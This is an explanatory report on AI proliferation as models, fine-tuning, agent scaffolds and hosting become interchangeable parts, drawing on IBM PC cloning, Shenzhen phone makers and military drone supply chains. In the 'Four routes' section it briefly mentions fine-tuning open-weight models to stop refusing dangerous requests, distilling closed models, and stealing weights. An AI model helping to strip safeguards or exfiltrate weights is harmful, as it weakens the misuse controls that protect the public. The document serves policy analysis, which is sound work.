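# How Dangerous AI Capabilities Spread When Models, Fine-Tuning and Agent Software Become Cheap Interchangeable Parts

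## Modules, capabilities and how they spread

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or coding assistant is the work of many organisations. One company designs the chips and another manufactures them, a laboratory trains the model, and other firms adapt it to a trade, add software around it and rent out the machines that run it. Outsiders can now buy or download most of these parts separately, so a group that could not have built such a system from scratch can assemble one. Personal computers, mobile phones and small drones went through a similar change earlier.

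Most of what people assemble this way is useful or harmless, but some of it is dangerous. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it, whether they copy, build, buy or steal it.

### Modules, interfaces and commodities

A module is a part of a system that people can make, buy and replace separately because it connects to the rest through a known interface. An interface is a set of agreed rules for connecting parts, such as a plug standard, a file format or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A lamp maker needs to know the socket's shape and voltage but not how the electricity is generated, so the electricity company can switch from coal to wind without telling the lamp maker.

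*The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, by the economists Clark and Baldwin (2002), describes this arrangement as a split between visible and hidden decisions. The visible decisions are "design rules" that everyone must follow. According to a summary by Managing Research Library, these rules cover which modules exist and what each one does, how the modules connect, and how to test whether a new module conforms. All other decisions are hidden inside a module, where its designers can change them without affecting anyone else's work.

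Many firms can then try to improve the same part at once. A failed attempt wastes only the work put into it, and a successful one fits into the existing system. Clark and Baldwin treat this as a financial option, a right to swap in a better version with no obligation to do so. The option is worth more when new designs vary widely in quality, and less when experiments are expensive or when so many other parts depend on the module that changing it means changing them too. Newcomers also benefit, because they can enter the business by mastering just one part, or use the finished system just by buying the parts.

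A commodity is a good whose suppliers are interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) uses corn and crude oil as examples. A module isn't necessarily a commodity, because a part can fit a standard socket and still have only one competent maker.

### Training, inference and access to the weights

The core of an AI system is a model, a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a training algorithm adjusts these weights over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.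 Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a question. Serving one user takes a tiny fraction of the hardware that training took. Anyone who has the file containing the trained model can use it without paying to train it. They still have to pay for inference, which has become more expensive for the hardest tasks because newer models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

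Developers choose who can have a model's weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host's. There are several levels of access in between, and some developers of closed models let customers adjust a model without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is usually less open than an open-source one, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

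The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. Those models are closed, and open-weight models reach the same level after a lag that Bengio and colleagues put at less than a year.

### The stack of AI parts

Engineers speak of the AI "stack", meaning the layers from hardware up to the finished product. Five of them matter most for proliferation.

| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it | How easily a substitute fits |
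|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Perform the calculations for training and inference | Nvidia and AMD design them; TSMC manufactures them, using machines from ASML | With difficulty: makers are few, and software often needs rework to run on another maker's chips |
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for closed models; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral for open-weight ones | Easily among models of similar ability; at the frontier the choice is small |
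| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on a small dataset, to change its behaviour or skills | Model developers, as a paid service; makers of free software tools; data-labelling firms such as Scale AI | The tools are easy to replace, but the resulting adjustment usually fits one model only |
| Scaffold (or harness) | Gives the model tools, memory and a loop of action, so that it can work as an agent | AI laboratories, with products such as Claude Code; free projects such as Goose and Pi | Easily, after some testing |
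| Hosting | Stores the model and runs it for users | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; smaller firms such as Together AI; or users on their own machines | Easily for open-weight models; closed models run only where the developer permits |

Computing hardware is the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, then measured how unevenly those relationships are spread across companies. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's share. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. The 740 computing hardware companies are as concentrated as 18 equal-sized ones, the 1,204 model companies as about 28, and the 559 data companies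 as about 38. The shares count reported relationships rather than sales, and the search started from 36 large model developers, so the figures are better for ranking the layers than for estimating how concentrated each one is. Shares of revenue would probably show more concentration.

Higher up, the connections are simple. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that developers who build on someone else's model send it inputs and receive outputs, often without seeing its inner workings. Because the inputs and outputs are text, one model is fairly easy to exchange for another. For example, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, for a forensic analysis. The connection between models and tools is also becoming standard. An essay from the technology publisher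 O'Reilly points to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets any application reach any tool or data source without a custom link for each pair.

Who does what in fine-tuning depends on who holds the model's weights. When a law firm's supplier adapts a closed model, the model's developer provides the model and the computing power, and the supplier provides legal data and expertise. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) calls this arrangement co-creation. If the model is open-weight, the supplier can fine-tune it without the developer's involvement.

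Hosting is easy to overlook because large companies often host their own models. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes a model's creators from its hosts and its users. This distinction matters for control because the host is the one who can see what users ask for and cut off their access.

None of these parts is perfectly interchangeable. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines a working stack of 48 open-source projects, which pulls in 11,508 software packages and about 392 million lines of code. It finds that AI systems have "undeclared behavioral couplings", dependencies that no tool records or checks. A fine-tuning add-on works with the model it came from. A search index built with one text-encoding model does not match another model. Instructions that produce neatly formatted answers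 with one model may not do so with its replacement.

A mismatch may make the system worse without crashing it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, while customers had no earlier version to return to. According to Managing Research Library, modularity is worthwhile only if the split between visible and hidden decisions is precise and complete, a standard that AI meets only loosely. A competent team will probably need a few days of testing and repair after each swap. The problem is worse for a novice, who may not notice that anything is wrong.

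### Commoditization as a matter of degree

Kannegieter argues that frontier models could become commodities in two ways. Open-weight models could catch up with closed ones, or rival laboratories could keep matching each other's advances so quickly that no lead lasts. Either way, profits would move from the models to the applications built on them or to the chips and data centres they run on. Safety policy would change too, because a laboratory's safeguards apply only to people who use its models. These safeguards are measures to prevent misuse, from training a model to refuse requests to monitoring its users, and they would prevent much less of it if an equivalent model were available elsewhere.

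Kannegieter judged in March 2025 that AI had not become a commodity. That is still true at the frontier, because the strongest models remain closed and come from a handful of firms. But someone who needs a summary of a contract can choose among dozens of adequate models and pick the cheapest. Whether AI is a commodity therefore depends on the task, and assessing proliferation means establishing whether the models that anyone can get can do a given dangerous task.

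There is also some movement away from modularity. In O'Reilly's essay, the developer Drew Breunig complains that each new frontier model moves more of a product's behaviour from layers that customers can edit into the weights, which they cannot. Such a model is less like a component and more like a finished product that customers rent.

### Parts, capabilities and harmful acts

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. The conditions matter because a capability belongs to the assembled system, and having one part does not guarantee it. A set of weights alone can generate instructions for finding flaws in a network. The same weights may be able to carry out the search when connected to a scaffold with a command line, but with too few chips the search may be too slow to be useful.

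A harmful act also requires skill, materials, money and access to a target, which economists would call complementary inputs. These differ greatly from one kind of harm to another. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory, ingredients and hands-on skill, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts find it hard to say how much such material barriers still hold people back. A cyberattack happens mostly in software, so AI can supply a larger share of what it requires, although the attacker still has to find a vulnerable target.

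Evidence about one step is therefore weak evidence about the next. A million downloads of a model does not mean a million working agents, let alone a million attacks. For the same reason, withholding a part can prevent harm only if the people denied it have no good substitute.

### Four routes to a capability

The cheapest way to acquire a capability is to copy a model that already has it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all its capabilities and pays only for storage and the chips to run it. Nobody monitors what they do next, and they can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A hosting site can take the model down, which stops many casual users but not those who kept a copy.

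Rebuilding means training one's own model. Doing this from scratch is expensive, but distillation shortens the process by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation also works on closed models, because it needs only their outputs. Since it requires an existing teacher, it helps builders follow the frontier but cannot by itself advance it.

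A customer who rents a capability can use it without having the part that produces it. The supplier can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close the account. This control weakens when other firms stand between the supplier and the customer. In data from Cen and colleagues, for example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. The developer in such a chain may depend on the intermediary to identify the customer.

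The last route is to steal the weights of a closed model, by breaking into a company's computers or with help from an insider. A thief would get a frontier model immediately and could use it without supervision. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

One route can also lead to another. A company can rent a closed model, distil it into a smaller one and publish the weights, which anyone can then copy. A rule that covers only one route may do little more than push people to use another.

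### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that many users depend on and few suppliers control, so governments or companies can enforce rules there. Controlling one is usually profitable. Baldwin (2014) argues in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities* that firms create and capture value at the bottlenecks of a technical system. This gives the holder of a scarce part a strong reason to keep it scarce, and gives its customers and rivals a reason to work around it.

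Chips are the standard example in AI. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) quotes an influential description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", with a very concentrated supply. Much policy rests on that description and on what Kembery calls the "Big Compute" paradigm, the assumption that dangerous models will need enormous, visible clusters of chips. In Kembery's alternative, the "Proliferation" paradigm, the assumption is that models will be smaller, easier to hide, easier to extend with tools, trained on scattered hardware and often open-weight.

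Both pictures are partly true in 2026, because the largest models are still trained in data centres that are hard to conceal, while capable open-weight models circulate freely. How much weight each deserves depends on what capabilities people gain when they obtain each part of the stack, and on where in the supply chain anyone can still enforce a rule.

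## How computers and phones came to be cloned from standard parts

Early computers were not modular. A company that replaced its machine often had to rewrite its programs, and engineers designed each new model "from the ground up" (*Design Rules*, quoted in Harvard Gazette, *The impact of modularity on the computer industry*, 2000). IBM changed this in the mid-1960s with System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs and accepted the same attachments. System/360 is a central case in *Design Rules*, the book in which Baldwin and Clark set out their theory of modularity.

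IBM intended to sell every part of the system itself. But the connections between parts were too simple to patent, as Baldwin explains in a retrospective on the book, so other firms could build storage and memory devices that plugged into IBM's machines. These devices were always cheaper than IBM's and often faster. IBM fought back with lawsuits and with changes to its prices, contracts and interfaces. The courts mostly sided with IBM but awarded small damages, and by then its rivals were well established. More than 200 firms had entered the computer industry by 1980, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems.

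### Why modules multiply experiments

Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, uses an example to show why so many small firms could compete with IBM. A computer has four parts: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Redesigning any part is equally likely to raise or lower its value by $20. Suppose two redesigns succeed and two fail. If the parts depend on one another, the customer must take all four new designs or none, and the gains and losses cancel out. If the parts are modules, the customer can take only the two better designs and gain $40.

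Averaged over all possible outcomes, a maker who can only accept or reject the whole redesign still gains less ($15) than one who can judge each part separately ($40). If a second team independently redesigns everything, the averages rise to about $26 and $60. That team adds one more experiment when the maker must judge the redesign as a whole, and four when the maker can judge each part.

Clark and Baldwin subtract the cost of splitting up a system from the combined option value of its modules. Pil and Cohen argue that modularity makes products easier to copy but also helps the original maker find improvements faster. An innovator can therefore stay ahead of its imitators if it moves quickly enough, but IBM did not do so with its next modular computer.

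### The IBM PC and its one proprietary part

IBM launched its Personal Computer (PC) in 1981, into a market full of small computers that could not run one another's programs. By the end of the decade, few rivals were left. Creatures of Thought's *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) lists the survivors: old Apple IIs in schools, a few Amigas and Atari STs in shops, and Macintoshes in the offices of designers and writers.

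The IBM PC team had about a year to finish the project, according to Two Thirds Done's memoir *IBM PC 40th Anniversary* (2021), and met the deadline by buying parts instead of designing them. Intel supplied most of the important chips, including the 8088 processor and the chips that handled timing and memory access. Anyone else could buy them too, which made most of the PC impossible to patent, according to InformIT. Microsoft supplied the operating system under a licence that left it free to sell the software to other computer makers.

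IBM also published the details of how the machine worked. Its technical reference manual contained the circuit diagrams, the function of each connector pin and the source code of the built-in software, according to Microsoft's *Why do we all use Wintel machines these days?*. This gave other firms all the information they needed to make expansion cards or the whole computer.

The exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program on a chip that starts the computer and passes requests from the operating system to the hardware. *Opening the Beige Box* (2009), a set of lecture slides, identifies it as the PC's only unique piece of intellectual property. Anyone could read the code in the manual, but copyright law protected it. According to Advent of Computing (2019), Eagle and Cordata simply copied it, and IBM sued them. The law was not an obstacle in every country. The Computer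 History Museum notes that Eastern Bloc countries had been cloning Western computers since the days of mainframes.

Clean-room design was the legal way around copyright. One group of engineers studies the original program and describes exactly what it does. A second group, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. A BIOS written this way behaves like the original but contains none of its code. Columbia Data Products used this method for the first PC clone in June 1982, and Compaq announced its better-known portable that November. Compaq spent $1 million on its BIOS, according to This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones*.

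A clone had to be almost perfectly compatible with the IBM PC. Two popular programs, Microsoft Flight Simulator and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, gained speed by using undocumented features of IBM's hardware, so buyers used them to test clones' compatibility. Tom's Hardware's *This week in 1982, Compaq announced the first true IBM PC clone* describes earlier machines that were nearly compatible. Compaq's advantage over them was that its computer ran the software people already owned.

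A million dollars was still a barrier for a small firm. Phoenix Technologies removed it by writing its own clean-room BIOS in 1983 and 1984 and licensing it to any manufacturer, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. The BIOS had been the only part exclusive to IBM, so manufacturers could now buy every part they needed. Other suppliers combined many of the standard chips in IBM's design into a few larger ones, which left assemblers with even less to do.

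### How IBM lost control of its own standard

Compaq took a year to clone the first PC and six months to clone its successor, the PC-AT, according to I, Cringely's *Chapter Fourteen*. In 1986, Compaq released a computer with Intel's new 80386 processor before IBM did. IBM had wanted to delay using the processor because a faster PC would compete with models it was still selling. Other manufacturers copied Compaq's machine instead of waiting for IBM's. The Digital Antiquarian reports that business customers began to speak of "the Intel standard" rather than "IBM clone".

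IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with the PS/2, a new line that dropped parts of the old standard and required rivals to pay licence fees. A group of nine PC makers responded with a design for expansion cards that any manufacturer could use.

Baldwin measures the result by stock market value. In 1985 IBM accounted for more than half the value of the computer industry. Ten years later Microsoft was the most valuable company, followed by a shrunken IBM and then Intel. By then, firms that specialised in one layer, such as chips or software, held about three-quarters of the industry's value. The PC had become the dominant design, but IBM had lost most of the benefit of creating it.

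### Shenzhen's shanzhai phones

Mobile phones followed about twenty years later, with cheaper products and much smaller firms. "Shanzhai", roughly "bandit", is the Chinese name for phones from small manufacturers that often avoided taxes and official testing. Some imitated Nokia or Apple models, but many were original designs for buyers the big brands neglected, with features such as several SIM card slots, loud speakers or a torch for power cuts.

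Around 2000, making a phone required a large engineering department. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designed chips for DVD players, began work on a phone chipset in 2001. The chipset combined the part that handles the radio signal with the part that runs music and cameras, and MediaTek supplied the operating system with it. The established Chinese brands doubted its quality, and smaller firms did not know how to build a phone around it. MediaTek therefore added a "turnkey solution", consisting of a reference design for the circuit board, the software source code and instructions for completing the phone.

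*Platforms, Network Effects and Small Business Dynamics in China* (Ding and Pan, 2011) uses interviews in Shenzhen to study the phone industry. A design house that MediaTek set up to demonstrate its chipset usually needed three or four months to develop a phone. Firms that used other chipsets in 2003 generally needed six to nine months, and sometimes a year. MediaTek soon left the design business to avoid competing with its customers.

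Most of the companies in the resulting supply chain were tiny:

| Stage | Firms, about 2010 | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Chipset makers | MediaTek, Spreadtrum and a few others | Designed the chips, basic software and reference design |
| Design houses | About 500, of which 350 had 5 to 30 employees | Turned the reference design into a finished circuit board |
| Integrators | About 2,000, of which 1,650 had 5 to 30 employees | Chose the body, bought the screen, camera and other parts, and arranged assembly |
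| North Huaqiang Market | About 30,000 booths | Sold phones and parts to traders from China and abroad |

By 2010 these firms were making at least 400 million phones a year, at about 200 yuan (roughly $30) each. Two years earlier the figure had been about 150 million, or some 10% of the world market, according to *Shanzhai ("Bandit") Mobile Phone Companies* (Hoyt, Lee and colleagues, 2010). The two estimates may not cover the same firms, because Ding and Pan's 2010 figure includes every Chinese manufacturer outside the ten largest brands, but growth was still very fast. A sales manager told The New York Times, in a passage reproduced by China Digital Times, that making phones had once required a design house and software engineers, "but now, a company with five guys can do it".

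Five people could do it partly because integrators shared or avoided many costs. A mould for a phone's body cost 150,000 to 300,000 yuan, so several integrators would use the same one. Trading companies bought parts in bulk for design houses and charged a commission of 2 to 3%. Only about 350 of the 2,000 integrators had government permission to make phones, and most of the others skipped official testing, which cost 250,000 yuan and took 20 days.

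Nearly 200 Indian distributors started their own phone brands by ordering finished designs from Shenzhen, and the combined market share of Nokia, Samsung and LG in India fell from almost 100% to 60% in about three years.

About a third of the integrators closed or left the business between late 2010 and mid-2011. China Daily's *Ringing the changes* (2011) quotes a stallholder who blamed the falling price of branded phones. A few integrators grew into major brands, including OPPO. Parts kept getting cheaper, and in 2013 a complete phone cost $12 in Shenzhen. It had two main chips, and the one from MediaTek sold for about $2, according to Boing Boing's *How is a $12 phone possible?* (2013). Some phone parts were later used in small drones.

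### Where the profits went

The business scholar Clayton Christensen explained IBM's misfortune in a 2004 talk, which Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) reproduces. He began with the stage when products are not yet good enough for their users. Standard interfaces restrict designers, so the best product at this stage comes from a company that designs all the parts together, and that company earns most of the profit. IBM once had 70% of the computer market and 95% of the market's profits.

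Eventually the product becomes better than most customers need. They stop paying extra for performance and start to care about price, speed of delivery and choice, which favour modular designs. To beat Dell, a Compaq engineer can then only install a faster processor or a bigger disk, which Dell can buy too. The profit moves to the suppliers of whichever parts still limit performance. Christensen called this the law of conservation of modularity: when one layer becomes a commodity, an adjacent layer stops being one. On this account, IBM kept the once-profitable business of assembling computers and gave Intel and Microsoft the parts that would later earn the profit.

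The PC fits this law well but is weak evidence for it, because Christensen already knew how the PC's story had ended. Phones are a better test. In the same talk, Christensen described an earlier forecast that handsets would become modular and that the money would be in selling chipsets or operating systems to "a thousand Chinese assemblers". That was a good description of Shenzhen six years later, although Christensen had suggested Motorola as the chipset seller and it turned out to be MediaTek.

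The profits were less durable than the law might suggest. MediaTek's complete package at first let it charge premium prices, according to the blogger Sramana Mitra. Then Spreadtrum, a chip company from mainland China, increased its shipments from 35 million in 2009 to 110 million in 2010. MediaTek shipped 430 million that year, but the price of its chipset had fallen from $6–8 to $3–4. Intel faced much less competition in PC processors and kept its position for decades. A company that supplies the makers of a commodity evidently keeps its profits only if its own product is hard to replace.

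Not every product becomes modular. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* quotes Christensen worrying in 2012 that Android phones would do to the iPhone what PC clones had done to the Macintosh. Android took most of the market, but Apple kept designing each phone as a whole and earning very large profits. Many customers evidently still thought a better phone was worth paying for. The law is hard to apply in advance because someone has to judge when a product has become good enough, and for which customers.

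### What cloning required, and what clones could not make

Cloning began in both industries after a company documented how the parts fit together. IBM did this to attract makers of accessories and software, and MediaTek did it to sell chips. Neither company intended to help imitators, but imitators could use the documentation too.

Cloning phones took experienced people as well as documents. Most owners of Chinese design houses had come directly or indirectly from two phone makers, ZTE and Motorola China. A first wave left to start their own firms in 1999, and more than 90% of those firms went bankrupt. A second wave left in 2004, when MediaTek's package was available, and most of those firms survived. The market was also growing, so the package does not fully explain the difference, but the comparison suggests that the lack of a ready-made design had held experienced people back. Firms using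 the package still relied on experienced engineers, who took their bug fixes and software with them when they changed jobs. Firms with no licence from MediaTek got its development tools from friends and former colleagues.

Assemblers also needed a choice of suppliers for everything else. Shenzhen had about 6,000 firms that supported phone making, such as mould factories and circuit-board assemblers. Many such suppliers had first worked for foreign-founded or state-owned companies, and later for small local makers of video players and other electronics. An assembler that lost one source of screens or cases could find another nearby.

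The leading chips were the main exception to this modularity. Compaq could assemble a better computer than IBM, but it could not make a 386, and no integrator in Shenzhen could make a phone chipset. Baldwin observes that as circuits shrank, more functions moved onto single chips whose parts depend closely on one another, and that the steps in manufacturing them are just as interdependent. Newcomers therefore cannot enter by mastering one small piece. Spreadtrum, a new company, learned to design cheap phone chips, but this took specialised engineers, and the chips were not the most advanced of their day. MediaTek only designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them.

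How good a clone could be depended on the best chip that suppliers would sell to its maker. Intel sold its newest processor to Compaq, so a clone reached the frontier before IBM did. MediaTek's early chipsets were inferior to European and American ones, and shanzhai phones stayed at the cheap end of the market.

MediaTek could in principle have used its position as a chip supplier to decide who was allowed to make phones, but it had little reason to. It had only 134 licensed customers, and other design houses bought its chips from traders or licensed firms. Ding and Pan report that MediaTek took almost no action against these unlicensed buyers and regarded tolerating them as a marketing strategy. A chokepoint limits access only if the company that holds it wants to exclude someone or a government forces it to.

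### Copying phones and copying models

Each phone needs its own chipset, screen and battery, even if the design is free, whereas copying a model's weights takes only storage space and an internet connection. If MediaTek and its competitors had stopped selling chips, phone production in Shenzhen would have ended within months. But a developer that withdraws an open-weight model cannot stop people from using or copying the weights they already have.

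The BIOS is a closer parallel to model weights, because it was also a file that anyone could duplicate for almost nothing. Compaq had to spend $1 million on a replacement because IBM's BIOS was under copyright. The developer of an open-weight model has already given permission to copy it, so users need no clean room. Distilling a closed model resembles clean-room design because it reproduces the model's behaviour without access to its internal workings. However, a clean-room BIOS had to match IBM's almost exactly, while a distilled model usually acquires only some of the original's abilities.

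Weights are also harder to count. Most shanzhai firms did not appear in official statistics, but Ding and Pan could still estimate their output by taking the number of phone chipsets sold to Chinese manufacturers, 590 million in 2010, and subtracting the 184 million that went to the ten largest brands. Download figures for a model are a much poorer guide, since one download can produce any number of copies and many downloads are never used. Chips can still be counted, because they remain as difficult to clone as they were for Compaq, and every copy of a model needs them to run.

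## How military drones spread through off-the-shelf parts

The phone industry turned many of the parts in a small drone into cheap commodities. A drone stays level by measuring its tilt and movement many times a second, with the same kind of motion sensor that phones use to rotate the screen. Phones also created mass markets for tiny cameras and satellite-navigation receivers, and sales of phones and laptops paid for much of the improvement in lithium batteries. Motors and radio controls came from the model-aircraft hobby.

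A drone also needs an autopilot, the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Hobbyists and university researchers wrote free, open-source autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4, which run on cheap circuit boards from several makers. By the mid-2010s a customer could buy all these parts separately, or buy a finished quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors) from a company such as DJI in Shenzhen.

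### Islamic State's shop-bought drones

Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, used commercial drones for scouting and filming before it armed them. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, dates the group's first killing with a drone to October 2016, when a drone with a bomb hidden inside killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By January 2017 the group was publishing videos of quadcopters dropping small munitions. That spring, during the battle for Mosul, it carried out from 60 to over 100 such attacks a month.

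The attacks killed only a little over a dozen people, according to military officials, but they injured many more. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten victims a day. The American-led coalition controlled the air above the city but still had no good defence against the drones. The general in charge of US special operations recalled a 24-hour period in which 70 drones were in the air and troops could respond only with small arms.

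Islamic State bought its drones and related equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers did some of the buying through front companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. On one day in March 2015, one of them placed the same order for drone parts 12 times with a single company. The parts cost more than $16,000 in total and went to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a border crossing that the group held. The brothers' early purchases appear to have been legal.

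Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, used the serial numbers of nine of the group's drones to identify their sellers, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. None of these sellers is among the companies known to have supplied the brothers. One drone came from an Indian website in August 2016. Its owner activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and it turned up in northern Iraq soon afterwards.

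Closing one buying network made little difference because there were so many sellers. A drone strike killed one of the brothers in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates within days, but the bombing campaign peaked more than a year later. The coalition also tried to impose a no-fly zone on commercial drones over Mosul. Islamic State reportedly altered its drones to avoid it, though it is unclear how well this worked.

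By September 2017, reported sightings of Islamic State's drones had fallen to seven a month. The same models were still on sale, so a shortage of parts can't explain the fall. The group had lost Mosul, and the coalition was attacking its drone engineers, pilots and workshops. Rassler describes a campaign that had depended heavily on such people and facilities, with captured factories, a central committee for military manufacturing, and standard forms on which pilots recorded checks before and after each flight.

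### Mass production in Ukraine and Russia

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to its pilot, who usually flies it straight into the target. According to Vernon's *Fighting for Survival*, these drones weigh a few pounds and can fly 10 to 30 kilometres. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) dates their appearance on the battlefield to 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells.

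First-person-view (FPV) drones are cheap enough to use like ammunition. Just Security puts the cost at $300 to $400 each. *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (vctr.media, 2026) puts the April 2026 price of larger ones at 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (roughly $230 to $800), depending on equipment.

The table below combines several sources. Just Security gives Ukraine's FPV output for 2022 and 2025, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives its output of all military drones from 2023 to 2025. President Zelensky stated the 2026 total in July. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports his statement and a target of 20 million. The other figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, published in November 2026.

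| Year | Ukraine, FPV drones | Ukraine, all military drones | Russia, FPV drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | No figure | No figure |
| 2023 | No figure | 800,000 | No figure |
| 2024 | No figure | 2.2 million | No figure |
| 2025 | About 3 million | At least 4 million | About 4 million (Ukrainian estimate) |
| 2026 | 8–9 million (a soldier's estimate) | 10 million a year (Zelensky) | 7.3 million (planned, according to Ukrainian intelligence) |

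Nobody outside the two governments can check these numbers, and Ukrainian officials have reasons to exaggerate both their own output and the Russian threat. Still, the growth is hard to doubt. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and had ordered 5.5 times as many.

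More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones, from large factories to small specialists. In that respect the industry resembles Shenzhen's phone trade.

Drones now cause most of the deaths at the front. The National Security and Defense Council attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put the share of battlefield strikes by drones of every type at 95%. The council and Fedorov both have an interest in promoting drones, but Russian tactics have changed in a way that fits their claims. Yehor Firsov, the soldier and former member of parliament who made the estimate of 8 to 9 million, told RBC-Ukraine that Russian assault groups had shrunk from 30–50 soldiers early in the war to 2–4.

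### Foreign parts in Shahed drones

The Shahed-136 is a much larger, propeller-driven Iranian drone that carries a warhead hundreds of kilometres to a target and explodes on impact. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in 2022. That November, CAR's investigators examined wreckage in Ukraine, and FlightGlobal reports that they found American parts in the drones.

In July 2023 Conflict Armament Research examined two drones of the type that Russia calls the Geran-2, and concluded from their design and main components that Russia had started making its own version of the Shahed. Russia needed help as well as parts, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia's drone pipeline*, gives much of the credit to Iranian support and technical assistance.

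Russia made nearly 3,000 Shahed-type drones a month in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). Forecasts since then vary widely. McAuliffe cites Ukrainian intelligence that Russia would soon produce 1,000 drones a day. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the same intelligence service put Russia's order for the whole year at more than 100,000 drones, or fewer than 300 a day if the total is not far above 100,000.

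These drones cost far more than an FPV but much less than most missiles with a similar range. In *FP-1 vs Shahed*, Petriv cites estimates of about $193,000 for a Shahed and $55,000 for the FP-1, a long-range Ukrainian drone.

Most of a Geran-2's components come from outside Russia. Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components* describes an investigation that identified hundreds of parts, only a few dozen of them Russian. About 20 European companies made more than a hundred of the parts. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* reports the results of the same investigation, a collaboration between eight newsrooms.

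The parts are often ordinary. Ukrainian military intelligence told the German broadcaster DW that each Geran's control system contains eight to 12 German-made transistors, so small that their model numbers are visible only under a microscope. Russia's target of 40,000 Geran-2s a year would require up to 480,000 of them, a small number for an industry that supplies cars and household appliances.

### What the controls did

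The main international agreement on drone exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime, is older than all of these machines. Seven industrial countries, including the United States, set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest rules apply to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members have more freedom to approve exports of less powerful systems.

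FPV drones and quadcopters that carry grenades are far below both limits. A Shahed-136 easily exceeds the range limit, but its usual warhead weighs only about 50 kilograms, so the strictest rules don't cover it either. Iran, which makes it, is not a member of the regime anyway. The rules still make it harder to buy a large missile, but they were never likely to affect weapons that do their damage by being used in large numbers.

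The United States, the European Union and their allies tried to stop production more directly with sanctions that banned the sale of many kinds of electronics to Russia. Parts continued to arrive through front companies and third countries, as StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* (2025) explains. A Geran-2 that killed a man and his daughter in Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026 contained many newly manufactured foreign parts, according to Daly, so Russia was not just using up old stock.

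The sanctions seem to have changed where the parts came from. In CAR's data, which StateWatch cites, American components fell from 82% of those identified in Shaheds in 2022 to 57% in 2024. Ukrainian intelligence told DW that up to 60% now come from China. These percentages cover only the parts that investigators could identify in the wreckage they found, so small differences mean little. Despite the sanctions, Russian production rose steeply between 2022 and 2024. Sanctions probably made parts more expensive, because every intermediary takes a share, but not scarce enough to limit output.

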